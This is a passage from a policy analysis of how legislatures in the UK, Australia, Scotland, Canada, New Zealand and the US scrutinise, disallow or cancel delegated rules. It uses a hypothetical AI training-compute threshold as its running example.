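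Scrutiny was less successful in another case that year. A visa condition stops some foreign students from taking courses in critical technology without the minister's approval, and a new instrument allowed a computer program to make decisions under that condition. The minister assured the committee that the program would only approve applications, not refuse them, and said the detailed rules were sensitive. The committee welcomed the assurance but still could not tell what criteria the program would use. An AI agency could also say that the details were sensitive if it based a threshold on confidential tests of dangerous abilities.

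### Scotland, Canada and New Zealand

In Scotland, the Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee considered 270 instruments at 33 meetings between May 2025 and April 2026, about eight per meeting. The Scottish Government laid 260 of them. Of these, 110 followed the negative procedure, 101 followed the affirmative procedure and 46 had no parliamentary procedure.

The committee reported 28% of instruments in the first quarter of that year, some of them for several faults. It made an unprecedented announcement about the problem in the main chamber, and its convener (chair) raised it with the First Minister. The rate then fell back to near its historical average. The publicity may have helped, but a quarter covers only 60 or 70 instruments on average, so the rate could also have fallen by chance.

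In the Scottish Parliament, one committee does the legal check on a rule, and then the "lead" committee for the subject considers whether the rule is a good idea. A compute threshold could therefore go to members who know something about technology or the economy, though they might know little about training AI models. The legal committee also makes recommendations on the powers in a bill while it is going through Parliament, and these have often led to closer scrutiny of a power or a new duty to consult before using it. Such changes can matter more than correcting a single instrument, because they apply each time a minister uses the power.

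Canada's Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations, which has members from both Houses, looks mainly at whether regulations are lawful. It works largely by correspondence with departments, and its files can stay open for years. It presented its report *Review of Statutory Instruments* to the House of Commons on 6 November 2025 (openparliament.ca, 2025). Correspondence this slow would be of little use for correcting one wrong figure in a threshold that changes every quarter. It could still help correct a faulty method for counting computation, since a department would probably copy the same wording into each new version.

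New Zealand's Regulations Review Committee also tests regulations on legal and constitutional grounds. By convention, an opposition member chairs it. Members of the public can complain to it about a regulation, which gives a developer a way to bring an expert's view to the committee. But the complaint has to fit one of the committee's grounds, for example that the minister used the power in an unexpected way, so arguing that an AI threshold should be twice as high would not be enough on its own.

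### Who could judge a compute threshold

The workload is clearest in Australia, where the Senate committee held 14 scrutiny meetings in 2024 and considered an average of 107 instruments at each. Its annual report describes four staff posts, a secretary and three research officers, which works out at 375 instruments per post. If each person worked about 1,700 hours in the year, they would have had about four and a half hours per instrument, including time spent on letters to ministers and the committee's reports. The report also lists eight people who worked there at some point in 2024. Even if all eight had worked the full year, the average would have been about nine hours.

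The British Joint Committee had published at least 53 reports by the end of its session, an average of at most about 25 instruments per report. The Scottish average is lower, at eight per meeting, although that committee also examines bills. The work behind these averages varies widely, since a one-page order may take minutes and a long set of regulations may take days.

A threshold that changed every quarter would add only four instruments a year to any of these totals, so the committees could find time to read them. They would have more trouble judging the threshold itself. That requires knowing what models trained with a given amount of computation can do, how quickly developers are learning to get the same results with less computation, and how reliably a regulator can check a developer's estimate. The committees' work does not normally require this knowledge. The Senate committee's outside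 adviser in 2024 was a legal scholar, and the Joint Committee depends on lawyers. None of the posts listed for the Senate or Lords committee is specifically for a scientist or engineer.

The Lords committee is the best placed of these committees to try, because its remit includes policy. If a department lowered a threshold from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and said this would raise the number of regulated developers from 6 to 15, the committee's advisers could ask how the department had reached 15, what compliance would cost each developer and whether it had considered other thresholds. If a trade body had told the department that the true number was 40, they could ask about the difference. They could not easily judge whether the department's tests of model abilities supported 5 × 10²⁵ better than 3 × 10²⁵.

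Outside experts could fill some of that gap. The Lords committee lists the instruments it is considering and invites submissions on them, so a university laboratory or an AI company could send it an analysis. Companies that the threshold would bind have the strongest reason to respond and often the best data, but they have an interest in a higher figure. A committee without its own expert would find it hard to tell a sound objection from a self-serving one. An independent researcher would need to learn about the instrument and write a response within a few weeks, probably without pay.

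Some people would say that committees should not judge such figures, because an agency with specialist staff is more likely to choose a good one, and should instead make the agency publish its reasons so that experts can challenge them. The Australian biosecurity case shows that a legal committee can make an agency do this. But publishing the reasons only helps if someone competent reads them and can get the figure changed. The Senate committee can pass on an expert's doubts about the evidence or consultation behind a threshold, but its remit does not include deciding whether the figure should be higher or lower.

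## Debates, disallowance motions and rejections

A committee can criticise an instrument, but only a chamber can cancel it. Any member can usually propose cancelling it. Britain and Australia have opposite rules on the more important question of whether the instrument survives if the chamber never gets round to the proposal.

### Praying against an instrument in the UK

An MP or peer who objects to a negative instrument has 40 days to table a prayer. If either House agrees to it, the government must revoke the instrument. Members can still propose revocation after the 40 days, but Vangimalla and West (2022) point out in *Living on a prayer (motion)* that the legal effect of passing such a motion is untested.

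The Commons sets aside no time for prayers, which are motions to annul a minister's rule, so ministers, who control most of its timetable, decide whether and when MPs debate them. An opposition party can also use one of the days on which it chooses the subject to debate a prayer. The Leader of the Opposition has the best chance of getting a debate, because party managers negotiate over time in private.

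In the 2019–21 session, the government laid 904 negative instruments, 65% of all the instruments it laid. MPs prayed against 13 and debated eight (fewer than 1%). Five of the eight debates took place after the 40-day limit for annulment had passed, and the government fitted in three debates at the end of the session. Seven of the eight followed prayers from the Leader of the Opposition. The Lords, where the government does not control the timetable, debated motions on 16 negative instruments in the same session.

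MPs had similar trouble a generation earlier. A minister's answer in Hansard, the official record of debates, covers prayers from 1987 to the summer of 1992. MPs tabled 683, and the Commons never considered 491 of them (72%). It considered 181 of the 584 tabled by the Labour Leader of the Opposition (31%) and 11 of the 99 tabled by other MPs. MPs have since tabled far fewer prayers. They tabled 195 in the 1987–88 session alone. That figure counts motions and the later one counts instruments, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. MPs may have concluded that prayers were a waste of effort.

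Peers, unlike MPs, can also table a motion that criticises an instrument without cancelling it, for example by "regretting" it. In January 2022 they debated such a motion on regulations about the tax that debtors pay on enforcement fees. Peers complained that the regulations did nothing about seven years of alleged overcharging. By then the regulations had been in force for five weeks, and a minister had to answer the complaint in public.

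### How long the debates last

Affirmative instruments get a debate by default, but often a very short one. Vangimalla and West measured every debate on delegated legislation in the 2019–21 session:

| | Commons | Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Median debate, affirmative instruments | 20 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Median debate, negative instruments | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Shortest debate, negative instruments | 25 minutes | 41 minutes |
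| Affirmative debates of 10 minutes or less | 37 | 7 |

Members probably scrutinise instruments more seriously when they have chosen to debate them, but the length of those debates is weak evidence for this. The few negative instruments that are debated, out of hundreds, are the most disputed, and they would have produced long debates under any procedure. Length is also a crude measure of scrutiny, since a 20-minute debate on a single number might cover everything worth saying.

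For a compute threshold, the affirmative procedure would therefore guarantee a Commons debate of perhaps 20 minutes. The negative procedure would probably produce no debate, and any that did happen might last an hour but come too late to matter.

Between November 2023 and May 2024, MPs debated 154 instruments in temporary committees and six in the main chamber (Matthew England, *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*, 2024). Party whips in effect select the 16 to 18 MPs on each committee. An MP who learned about training computation to debate one AI threshold might not sit on the committee for the next.

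### Australia's opposite default

In Australia, once a member of either House has given notice of a disallowance motion within the first 15 sitting days, that House has 15 more to deal with it. If it has not voted by then and nobody has withdrawn the motion, the instrument is cancelled automatically. The chapter *Delegated legislation, scrutiny and disallowance* in the Senate's procedural manual, *Odgers' Australian Senate Practice*, traces this rule to the 1930s. Maurice Blackburn, a Labor MP, had pointed out how easily a government could avoid a disallowance motion by leaving it undebated.

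Suppose ministers in the UK and Australia each lower a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one member of each legislature objects the next day, and both governments ignore the objection. In the UK the new threshold stays in force after the 40 days run out, so the minister gains from delay. In Australia it lapses after 15 sitting days, so the minister has to make sure that the chamber votes.

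In March 2026 Penny Wong, who leads the government in the Australian Senate, proposed dates for four disallowance motions, with at most 30 minutes for each before a vote. The Senate agreed, according to OpenAustralia (2026), which republishes the record of debates. The instruments covered naval nuclear safety, help for home buyers, digital identity and shops' acceptance of cash. In the Commons, ministers could have left all four motions undebated.

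Under the Australian default, an objector can benefit from delay. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, gave notice of a motion to disallow the naval nuclear safety regulations on 5 November 2025. Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance Alert 2026* (2026) shows that the motion was postponed four times that month. The vote was set for 10 March 2026, 125 days after the notice, and the regulations stayed in force throughout. If they had contained a compute threshold, AI companies would have spent those four months complying with a limit that the Senate might remove.

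Counting in sitting days makes the wait longer and harder to predict. The Parliament of Australia's *Senate disallowable instruments list* (2026) shows that on 12 May 2026 senators still had all 15 sitting days to give notice against instruments tabled on 1 April. If the Senate sat for 60 days a year, the two periods of 15 sitting days would together take about six months. An election can prolong the process, because an unresolved notice lapses when the parliament ends and the time for objecting starts again in the next one.

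### What a successful motion does to a number

Australian chambers, unlike either British House, can disallow a single provision of an instrument and leave the rest in force, but they cannot substitute a different figure. If a chamber disallows an instrument that replaced an earlier rule, the earlier rule comes back into force from that day, so disallowing the cut to 5 × 10²⁵ would normally restore the 10²⁶ threshold.

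That depends on senators cancelling the right provision. In 2009 the Senate considered disallowing one item in the table of Medicare rebates, the payments patients receive towards medical bills. The old table would not have come back, because a separate provision had repealed it and would have remained in force. There would have been no rebate for that item. If the Senate disallowed a new compute threshold but left the repeal of the old one in place, there might be no threshold for AI companies.

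After a disallowance, the minister cannot make an instrument "the same in substance" for six months unless the chamber agrees. Parliament added this rule in 1932, after James Scullin's government promptly remade waterfront labour regulations that the Senate had disallowed. But ministers can dispute what counts as the same. In 2015 the Senate disallowed an increase in court fees, and within six months the government made a new regulation with a $5 difference. A Federal Court judge held that the ban applied only to a rule identical in substance or legal effect, and refused to declare the new fees invalid. The Senate then had to disallow them as well.

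On that reading, a minister whose threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ was disallowed could probably replace it with 5.1 × 10²⁵. An earlier High Court judgment took a broader view, under which a rule with largely the same effect would also be barred. That view would prevent this, but it might also stop an agency from issuing a corrected figure soon after a defeat, even if the new figure answered the senators' objection.

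### Rejections at Westminster

The Commons last voted down a motion to approve an instrument, a scheme for dock labour, on 24 July 1978. It last voted to annul one, an order that ended the maximum retail price for paraffin, on 24 October 1979. Both dates come from a list in Hansard (2002), which officials of both Houses compiled from records they warned might be incomplete.

The list has 17 Commons entries since 1945, but it overstates how often MPs defied a government. The government itself proposed the rejection in six of them, including four orders on constituency boundaries in 1969. In another, the Speaker refused to allow a vote because the copy before the House was defective. In the two entries after 1979, MPs disapproved changes to the immigration rules in December 1982 and refused to approve a railway order in July 1996. The usual count leaves both out, because immigration rules are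 not statutory instruments and the railway order went through a special procedure for transport schemes.

The Lords have also chosen to reject very few instruments. In Hansard (1995), Viscount Cranborne, then Leader of the House, told peers that they had every right to vote directly on delegated legislation but by convention did not. The Lords refused to approve sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in 1968. In February 2000 they annulled rules for the first elections to the Greater London Authority and refused to approve a related order on election expenses. In March 2007 they refused an order on the location of casinos, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments* (2015).

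The vote with the largest consequences came on 26 October 2015, when the Lords withheld agreement to the regulations on tax credits. The government dropped the planned cuts the following month. It also asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the Lords, to review the House's powers over delegated legislation. The Cabinet Office's *Strathclyde Review* (2015) considered three options:

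- removing the Lords from the process altogether
- asking the Lords to write down and respect limits on their veto
- replacing the veto with a power to ask the Commons to think again, after which MPs could insist.

Strathclyde recommended the third option, along with steps to ensure that bills left less to instruments. He argued that an unelected House should not have the final say, and that the Lords already give way to the Commons on bills. An opponent could reply that MPs seldom examine an instrument closely the first time, so a second Commons vote might add little.

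The Lords still have the veto but have continued to avoid using it. UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)* lists nine attempts to block a draft affirmative instrument between December 2018 and July 2025, all of which failed. They include motions against regulations on genetically modified organisms, identity checks for voters and foreign ownership of newspapers.

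This record suggests that peers would be unlikely to reject a compute threshold because they thought the figure was wrong. A joint committee of both Houses concluded in 2006 that opposition parties should not defeat an instrument "simply because they disagree with it", but might do so in exceptional cases, such as when an instrument contains something that belongs in an Act. Peers would therefore have a better argument against extending AI duties to a new kind of company by regulations than against lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵.

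### The Australian record

The Australian Senate rejects more instruments than either British House. This table combines Parliament of Australia's *Notices of motion for disallowance 1991–2011* with the figures to June 2018 in Parliament of Australia (2018). The governing coalition had a Senate majority from July 2005 to June 2008, so 2006 and 2007 have their own row.

| Period | Notices given | Withdrawn | Voted down | Carried |
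|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2005 | 719 | 482 (67%) | 114 (16%) | 60 (8%) |
| 2006–2007 | 81 | 51 (63%) | 17 (21%) | 0 |
| 2008 to June 2018 | 259 | 138 (53%) | 46 (18%) | 44 (17%) |
| Total | 1,059 | 671 (63%) | 177 (17%) | 104 (10%) |

The remaining notices lapsed, were still before the Senate or led to automatic disallowance. According to the Senate's manual, there were about 52,000 disallowable instruments over roughly the same years, so the Senate carried about one motion for every 500 instruments. The number varied with politics, with 14 motions carried in each of 2000 and 2014 and none in the two years when the government had a Senate majority all year.

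Notices of disallowance motions come either from the Senate's scrutiny committee, over technical faults, or from individual senators. The Senate has never rejected a committee recommendation to disallow an instrument. Individual senators can give notice because they dislike the policy, and their motions more often go to a vote. A notice disputing the size of a compute threshold would normally come from an individual senator.

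The published lists include notices from both the committee's chair and individual members of parliament. *Disallowance alert 2025* (Parliament of Australia, 2025), which covers the start of that year, records that the chair gave notice against parking rules for national land on 10 February and withdrew it three days later. A motion from a member of the House against one item of health spending was still unresolved. The 2026 list opened with three notices from individual senators, held over from November 2025, on naval nuclear safety, help for home buyers and digital identity. Two more had been added by early February, one from a senator on cash acceptance and one from the committee's chair on rules for aged care (Parliament of Australia, 2026).

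An objection can succeed within days or only after months. Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance Alert 2022* (2022) shows that two senators gave notice in February 2022 against regulations on firms that advise shareholders how to vote, and the Senate disallowed the regulations two days later. In the same month another senator gave notice against a 2021 instrument that supported investment in electricity generation. The Senate refused to disallow it in March but disallowed it in October, after an election had changed the Senate's membership.

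The automatic rule can also cancel instruments in the House of Representatives, where the government normally has a majority. On 21 November 2022, regulations on spending by the prime minister's department lapsed because the House had not dealt with a motion from Monique Ryan, an independent MP. The previous government had made the regulations, so the new one may have been content to lose them. In 1996 a new government deliberately used its House majority to cancel its predecessor's regulations, which avoided making a repealing instrument that the Senate could have struck down. Some disallowances suit ministers, so a count of them can overstate how often a legislature has checked its government.

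### Canada and New Zealand

Canada and New Zealand also have an automatic default, but there a committee or its members can start it. In Canada, the joint scrutiny committee can report a resolution that a regulation should be revoked. Under the Statutory Instruments Act, each House is treated as having adopted the resolution after 15 sitting days unless a minister asks for a vote. If both Houses adopt the resolution, the body that made the regulation must revoke it. *The Table* (2005), the Society of Clerks-at-the-Table's journal for parliamentary officials, compared Commonwealth legislatures and reported that Canada was making about 3,000 instruments a year. Because the committee looks mainly at legality, it would probably never propose revoking a threshold that was lawful but badly chosen.

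In New Zealand, any MP can propose disallowance, but only a motion from a member of the Regulations Review Committee makes the instrument lapse automatically if the House has not dealt with the motion after 21 sitting days. The House can also amend an instrument by resolution, so it could in principle replace a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ with 3 × 10²⁵. That is unlikely without the minister's agreement, because the government usually controls the House.

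### Do ministers give way before a vote?

Defenders of these systems reply that rejections are rare because ministers change a rule, or don't make it, when they expect it to be rejected. An R Street Institute (2018) comparison of review committees made the related point that the threat of disallowance must be "practical and real".

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave a well-known version of this argument in a 1984 paper on congressional oversight of US agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators go looking for misconduct, from "fire alarms", in which legislators give citizens and interest groups ways to find out what agencies are doing and to complain. Legislators have good reason to prefer the second method, because it takes less time, directs them to problems that someone cares about, and lets them take credit for fixing those problems.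 A legislature that ignores most rules might therefore be overseeing them quite efficiently.

The argument depends on several conditions. Someone affected by a rule has to notice the problem while there is still time to object, and has to reach a member who can force a vote. The government must have a real chance of losing that vote, and losing must be worse for the minister than changing the rule. The minister also has to foresee all this.

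Low rejection counts could result from either deterrence or neglect. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to know what ministers do after someone objects. If deterrence works, ministers should withdraw or rewrite disputed instruments more often than undisputed ones, especially when a chamber might vote against them. Their concessions should also change the rule itself and not only its explanation. If legislators are neglecting the rules, ministers should leave disputed instruments alone, and it should make little difference whether a chamber has the votes to reject them.

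British withdrawals are rare and hard to interpret. Of the 459 instruments laid between November 2023 and May 2024, departments withdrew seven and laid six of them again. A department might withdraw an instrument because members objected or because it had found a typing error, and the total does not distinguish between these reasons. It also excludes any rule that a minister softened before laying it. The British record does show that one of the premises is very weak in the Commons, where ministers have had almost no reason to fear defeat since 1979.

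The threat from the Lords is more believable. The government's response to the tax credits vote suggests that ministers saw the veto as a real constraint. But the threat had not stopped them from bringing the regulations to a vote, and it is easier to discount because the Lords are reluctant to use the veto. In 2000, a royal commission on the Lords argued that a weaker power, which the Commons could override, would give the second chamber more influence, presumably because peers would feel freer to use it.

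The closest thing to an experiment is the two years in which the Australian government controlled the Senate, when ministers had little reason to fear defeat. If fear was the main reason they satisfied objectors, senators should have withdrawn far fewer notices in those years. The share withdrawn fell only slightly, from 67% in the earlier years to 63%. Ministers may have been answering the committee for other reasons, such as respect for its legal judgement or pressure from the government senators who sit on it. Or senators may have given up on motions they could no longer win. The figures do not show which, and two years is a short period.

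There is better direct evidence of concessions in Australia than in the UK, because the Senate committee publishes ministers' undertakings. Its 2024 figures showed that these usually improve the explanation of a rule and seldom change the rule itself. The undertakings support the idea that scrutiny deters ministers on matters of law and drafting, but they provide little evidence about whether a minister would change a numerical threshold.

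Disallowance did not deter some ministers. The Senate disallowed regulations that would have let Australia's renewable energy agency fund other technologies. RenewEconomy's *Senate rejects Taylor’s bid to redirect renewable energy funds* reported that the outcome depended on one senator who did not take part. The government made new regulations, the scrutiny committee gave notice of a motion to disallow them, and they lapsed on 28 March 2022 without a vote. RenewEconomy's *Senate again blocks Angus Taylor’s bid to redirect ARENA funds* reported the minister's office as saying that the government had not changed its position and would return to the matter. The Senate also disallowed aviation security regulations in September 2009. The government remade them once the six-month bar on doing so had ended, and the Senate disallowed them again in June 2010.

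These cases cannot show how common defiance is, because the disallowance figures omit plans that ministers quietly dropped. A better test would compare each rule as first proposed with its final version, and note who objected in between. For an AI threshold, this would be fairly easy if the agency had to publish a draft figure. If it proposed 3 × 10²⁵, a committee of senators objected, and the final figure was 5 × 10²⁵, a researcher could investigate whether the objection caused the change. That would be impossible if the agency published only the final figure.

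Even if legislators can rely on complaints to find bad rules, the people most likely to complain may all want higher thresholds. A developer with a model just above a proposed threshold knows that the rule will cost it money, and can hire lawyers and brief a senator within days. If the threshold is too high, the people at risk from an unregulated model may not learn that it exists until something goes wrong, long after the 40 days or 15 sitting days for challenging the rule have ended. An agency that changed its thresholds to avoid objections in the legislature would therefore tend to set them too high.

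## Congressional review in the United States

Congress has to pass a law to cancel an agency's rule because of the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Many Acts had contained "legislative vetoes", which let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without involving the president. The House of Representatives had used one to overturn the government's decision to let an immigrant, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The Court held that a measure with this kind of legal effect is lawmaking, so both chambers must pass it and the president must have a chance to veto it.

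The Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 makes it easier for Congress to pass a law overturning an agency's rule. Larkin's *Reawakening the Congressional Review Act* describes the Act as Congress's response to the end of the legislative veto.

### From the agency to the president

Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send it to the House, the Senate and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. According to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, the agency must also send a short statement about the rule, give its proposed starting date and say whether it is "major". A major rule is one that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs expects to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to have large effects on things like prices, jobs or innovation. GAO then has 15 days to report to Congress on each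 major rule. It checks whether the agency followed the required procedures but does not comment on the substance, so its report would not help a senator decide whether a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was too high.

A major rule must normally wait 60 days before it takes effect, counted from the later of the day Congress receives it and the day it appears in the Federal Register, the official journal. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) examined all 462 major rules from the four years of the Biden administration and found that 119 (26%) gave Congress too little time without claiming an exception, including 43 that allowed fewer than 30 days. Congress received some rules only after they were due to take effect. Confusion explains part of this, because the Act does not define when Congress has "received" a rule, and both chambers still require paper copies.

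Agencies claimed an exception for another 82 rules, citing "good cause" for 70 of them. Good cause lets an agency skip the delay if the usual public notice and consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An agency that discovered a dangerous ability in models just below its compute threshold could use this exception to lower the threshold at once. It might not need the exception, since a change that affected only a few companies might cost less than $100 million a year and so not count as major.

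The time limits for objecting apply to every rule, major or not. They are set out in the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* (2026):

- Members of either chamber have 60 calendar days, leaving out long adjournments, to introduce a joint resolution against the rule.
- After 20 calendar days, 30 senators can sign a petition that takes the resolution out of committee.
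- For 60 days on which the Senate meets, senators can call up the resolution and pass it by a simple majority.

Opponents of most bills can hold them up indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The CRA removes that obstacle for resolutions to overturn rules. The petition also lets a minority party with at least 30 senators move a resolution out of committee against the majority's wishes, a power that British opposition parties lack.

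If both chambers pass the resolution and the president signs it, the rule has no force, even if it was already in effect. The agency may not issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later Act specifically authorises it. The CRA fixes the wording of the resolution, so members can use it to cancel a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ but not to replace it with 5 × 10²⁵.

### The lookback

The Act's lookback provision stops agencies from avoiding review by sending rules to Congress just before a session ends. If a rule arrives during the last 60 working days of either chamber, Congress gets a new review period in the next session, as if it had received the rule on that session's 15th working day.

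The Congressional Research Service estimated that the lookback period for 2025 began on 19 August. Members had until late March 2026 to introduce resolutions against rules from that period, and the Senate had until late May to use the fast procedure. An agency that sent Congress a new compute threshold on 1 September 2025 would have waited almost nine months before the Senate could no longer use that procedure against it. The equivalent wait for a British minister is 40 days, plus any long recess.

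The lookback period runs backwards from the day Congress adjourns, so nobody can know its start date until then, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *After Midnight* points out. The Biden administration planned around it anyway, finishing its most important rules early in 2024, including limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants. The window turned out to open on 16 August. Jones and Revesz report in The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* that Congress cancelled only two of the more than 100 major rules that agencies issued after that date without a court-ordered deadline. They credit the White House office that managed the timetable, but Revesz ran that office at the time, so he is judging his own work. Still, this is better evidence of deterrence than the British or Australian records, although it shows that agencies changed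 the timing of their rules, not the content.

An agency that reset a compute threshold every quarter could not use this tactic, because its September and December figures would usually fall inside the window. A court deadline can also push a rule into the window. Of the 13 rules that Congress cancelled in the ordinary way in 2025, five had court-ordered deadlines that advocacy groups had won by suing the agencies. The ban on similar rules now limits what the agencies can do instead.

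### The record since 1996

In the Act's first 20 years, Congress cancelled one rule, a Labor Department rule meant to prevent injuries from badly designed work. The figures below cover resolutions that both chambers passed and come from Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025).

| Period | Passed by Congress | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2016 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
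| Trump's first term | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Biden's term | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Trump, 2025 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 42 | 17 |

Donald Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions (90%). GAO's list has one more, from 27 April 2026, against a Biden-era order that restricted mining in northern Minnesota. On 3 December 2026 the Senate sent Trump two more resolutions, which would cancel federal approval of Californian pollution rules for ships and harbour craft, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules for Ships* (2026). If he signs both, the total will reach at least 45.

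Congress has cancelled very few of the thousands of rules that agencies issue each year. Even if agencies had issued only 2,000 a year, the 42 cancellations by the end of 2025 would be about one rule in 1,400, whereas the Australian Senate carried a disallowance motion for about one instrument in 500. Congress cancels few rules even in the most favourable conditions. When the new Congress met in 2025, more than 1,000 rules were open to review, about 100 of them significant, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Biden Administration Rulemakings at Risk for Congressional Review Act Cancellation* (2025). Congress cancelled 13 of them in the ordinary way, or about 1%.

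Those 13 were not the most important either. They included a rule on motor vehicles in one national recreation area and efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. Of the 22 actions that Congress cancelled that year, 18 concerned the environment.

### Why party control matters most

Of the 43 actions on GAO's list, 42 came from a previous administration of the other party, and Congress cancelled them when the new president's party held both chambers. The exception is a 2017 arbitration rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency whose director President Obama had appointed.

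Presidents rarely sign a resolution against a rule from their own administration, and the other party usually has to control Congress for one to pass, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that tracks these resolutions. Obama vetoed five in 2015 and 2016, when Republicans held both chambers. Biden vetoed 11, although Democrats held the Senate throughout his term. Republicans got resolutions to him with help from moderate Democrats and others worried about tough elections, according to Brugger's *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (2026). Other resolutions pass one chamber and never reach the president. After the Federal Communications Commission withdrew its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic, Democrats got a resolution through the Senate, but the Republican House did not take it up (Cato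 Institute, 2020).

A change of president makes cancellation possible but does not guarantee it. Obama succeeded a Republican in 2009 and his party controlled both chambers, but he signed no resolutions cancelling rules.

The midterm elections of November 2026 will test the pattern again. Democrats are about to take control of Congress, and the Act "may take on a different role", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The lookback will give the new Congress another chance to vote on rules from late 2026, but Trump could veto any resolution against his own agencies' rules.

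Counting cancelled rules may miss some of the Act's value. Balla, Dooling and Perez studied how members introduced, supported and voted on resolutions, and found that both parties use them to oversee agencies, not only to cancel an outgoing president's rules. Members introduced 67 resolutions in 2017, more than in any other year from 1996 to 2022, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Congressional Review Act*. A resolution with no chance of success can still make senators vote on a rule in public, and an agency might soften its next rule to avoid that. The number of resolutions does not show whether any agency has done so.

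Congress would therefore be unlikely to overturn a new compute threshold in most years. The risk would be serious in the first months after an election that gave the White House and both chambers to the party opposed to the threshold. Better evidence for the figure might persuade a few senators, but when the agency issued it would probably matter more.

### Rules that Congress never received

Congress cannot review a rule on time if the agency does not report it. A 2014 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, found that agencies had not sent GAO many of the final rules published in the Federal Register, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Use the Congressional Review Act to strike rules not reported to Congress*. The institute, which campaigns against regulation, argues in *Many Federal Agency Rules and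 Guidance Documents are Still Not Properly Reported* that the problem continues and that Congress should treat unreported rules as invalid.

Under the Congressional Review Act, a rule cannot take effect before the agency submits it to Congress, but the Act gives Congress no way to review a rule that the agency never sends. In Australia, by contrast, an instrument stops having effect if the government misses the deadline for tabling it.

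Members of Congress have filled the gap with an informal practice. Any member can ask GAO whether an unreported action counts as a rule. If GAO says yes, both chambers treat the date of its opinion as the date of submission, and the 60-day periods begin, however old the action is. In 2018 Congress used this method to cancel a 2013 bulletin on car loans.

Republicans have used the practice against earlier administrations much more than Democrats have. During Trump's first term they asked GAO about eight Obama-era actions, and GAO found that seven were at least partly rules. In his second term they have asked about ten Biden-era actions. GAO found that eight were rules, and Congress cancelled six of those. GAO issued no opinions on Trump-era actions while Biden was president, according to The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

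In Trump's second term, Democrats have instead asked GAO about the current administration's actions. GAO classed seven out of ten as rules, but only one resolution had reached a vote by September 2026, and it failed 50–50 in the Senate. A failed attempt may do objectors lasting harm, because Congress gets only one chance to cancel a rule under the Act. The Regulatory Review essay therefore advises the opposition to consider waiting until it controls the White House and both chambers before asking GAO about an unreported action.

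Under this practice, an American agency that puts a compute threshold in guidance or on a web page might leave it open to cancellation for years, since GAO reads "rule" broadly and no time limit applies to its opinions. An Australian agency might avoid a vote by doing the same. Dudley and Balla (2026), in *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act*, advise agencies to notify Congress when they issue guidance, so that the period for objecting starts and then ends.

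### California's waivers and federal land plans

Nine of the 22 cancellations in 2025 concerned actions that agencies had not originally reported as rules. Three were about California's vehicle standards and six about the use of federal land.

The Clean Air Act allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant California waivers to set stricter vehicle pollution standards than the federal ones. The Biden administration granted one in 2023 and two in January 2025, one of which let the state in effect end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. It did not report the waivers to Congress because it considered each a decision on one state's request. GAO agreed in 2023 that such a decision was not a rule. In early 2025 Trump's EPA sent all three to Congress as rules. GAO repeated its opinion in March, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on their procedures, agreed with GAO in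 April.

On 21 May Republican senators used a series of procedural votes to declare that the waivers were rules, and the next day the Senate voted 51–44 to cancel the waiver on petrol cars. Axios' *Senate nixes California car-emission rules after procedural spat* (2025) described the procedural votes as effectively overriding the parliamentarian. One Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, voted with the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *In CRA first, Senate blocks an EPA waiver after procedural change* (2025). Trump signed all three resolutions on 12 June.

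The EPA has since sent Congress six more waivers, the oldest from 2009. On 3 December 2026 the Senate voted 51–46 on the approval for ships and 50–39 on the one for harbour craft. Governor Gavin Newsom of California said the next day that a federal court had already found it unlawful for the administration to submit those approvals, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules* (2026). Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, had defended sending them in an agency statement, saying "This is what the law requires".

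The other six cancellations were of Bureau of Land Management plans that set where companies may drill or mine on large areas of federal land. The bureau had not treated these plans as rules, but this time GAO agreed with the Republicans that they were. After GAO issued its opinions between June and September 2025, Congress cancelled plans covering parts of Alaska, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. Thirty-one legal scholars objected that this contradicted the long-standing view of what a land plan is.

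Jones and Revesz argue that Congress violated the Congressional Review Act (CRA) when it cancelled the waivers, because the Act applies only to rules. They also argue that the reasoning used to treat land plans as rules would apply to every plan since 1996, when Congress passed the Act. Plans that were not reported to Congress may then never have taken effect lawfully, which could cast doubt on existing oil and gas leases. Lawyers have begun to make this argument in court. Jones and Revesz also object that Congress acts quickly under the CRA and cannot amend what it cancels.

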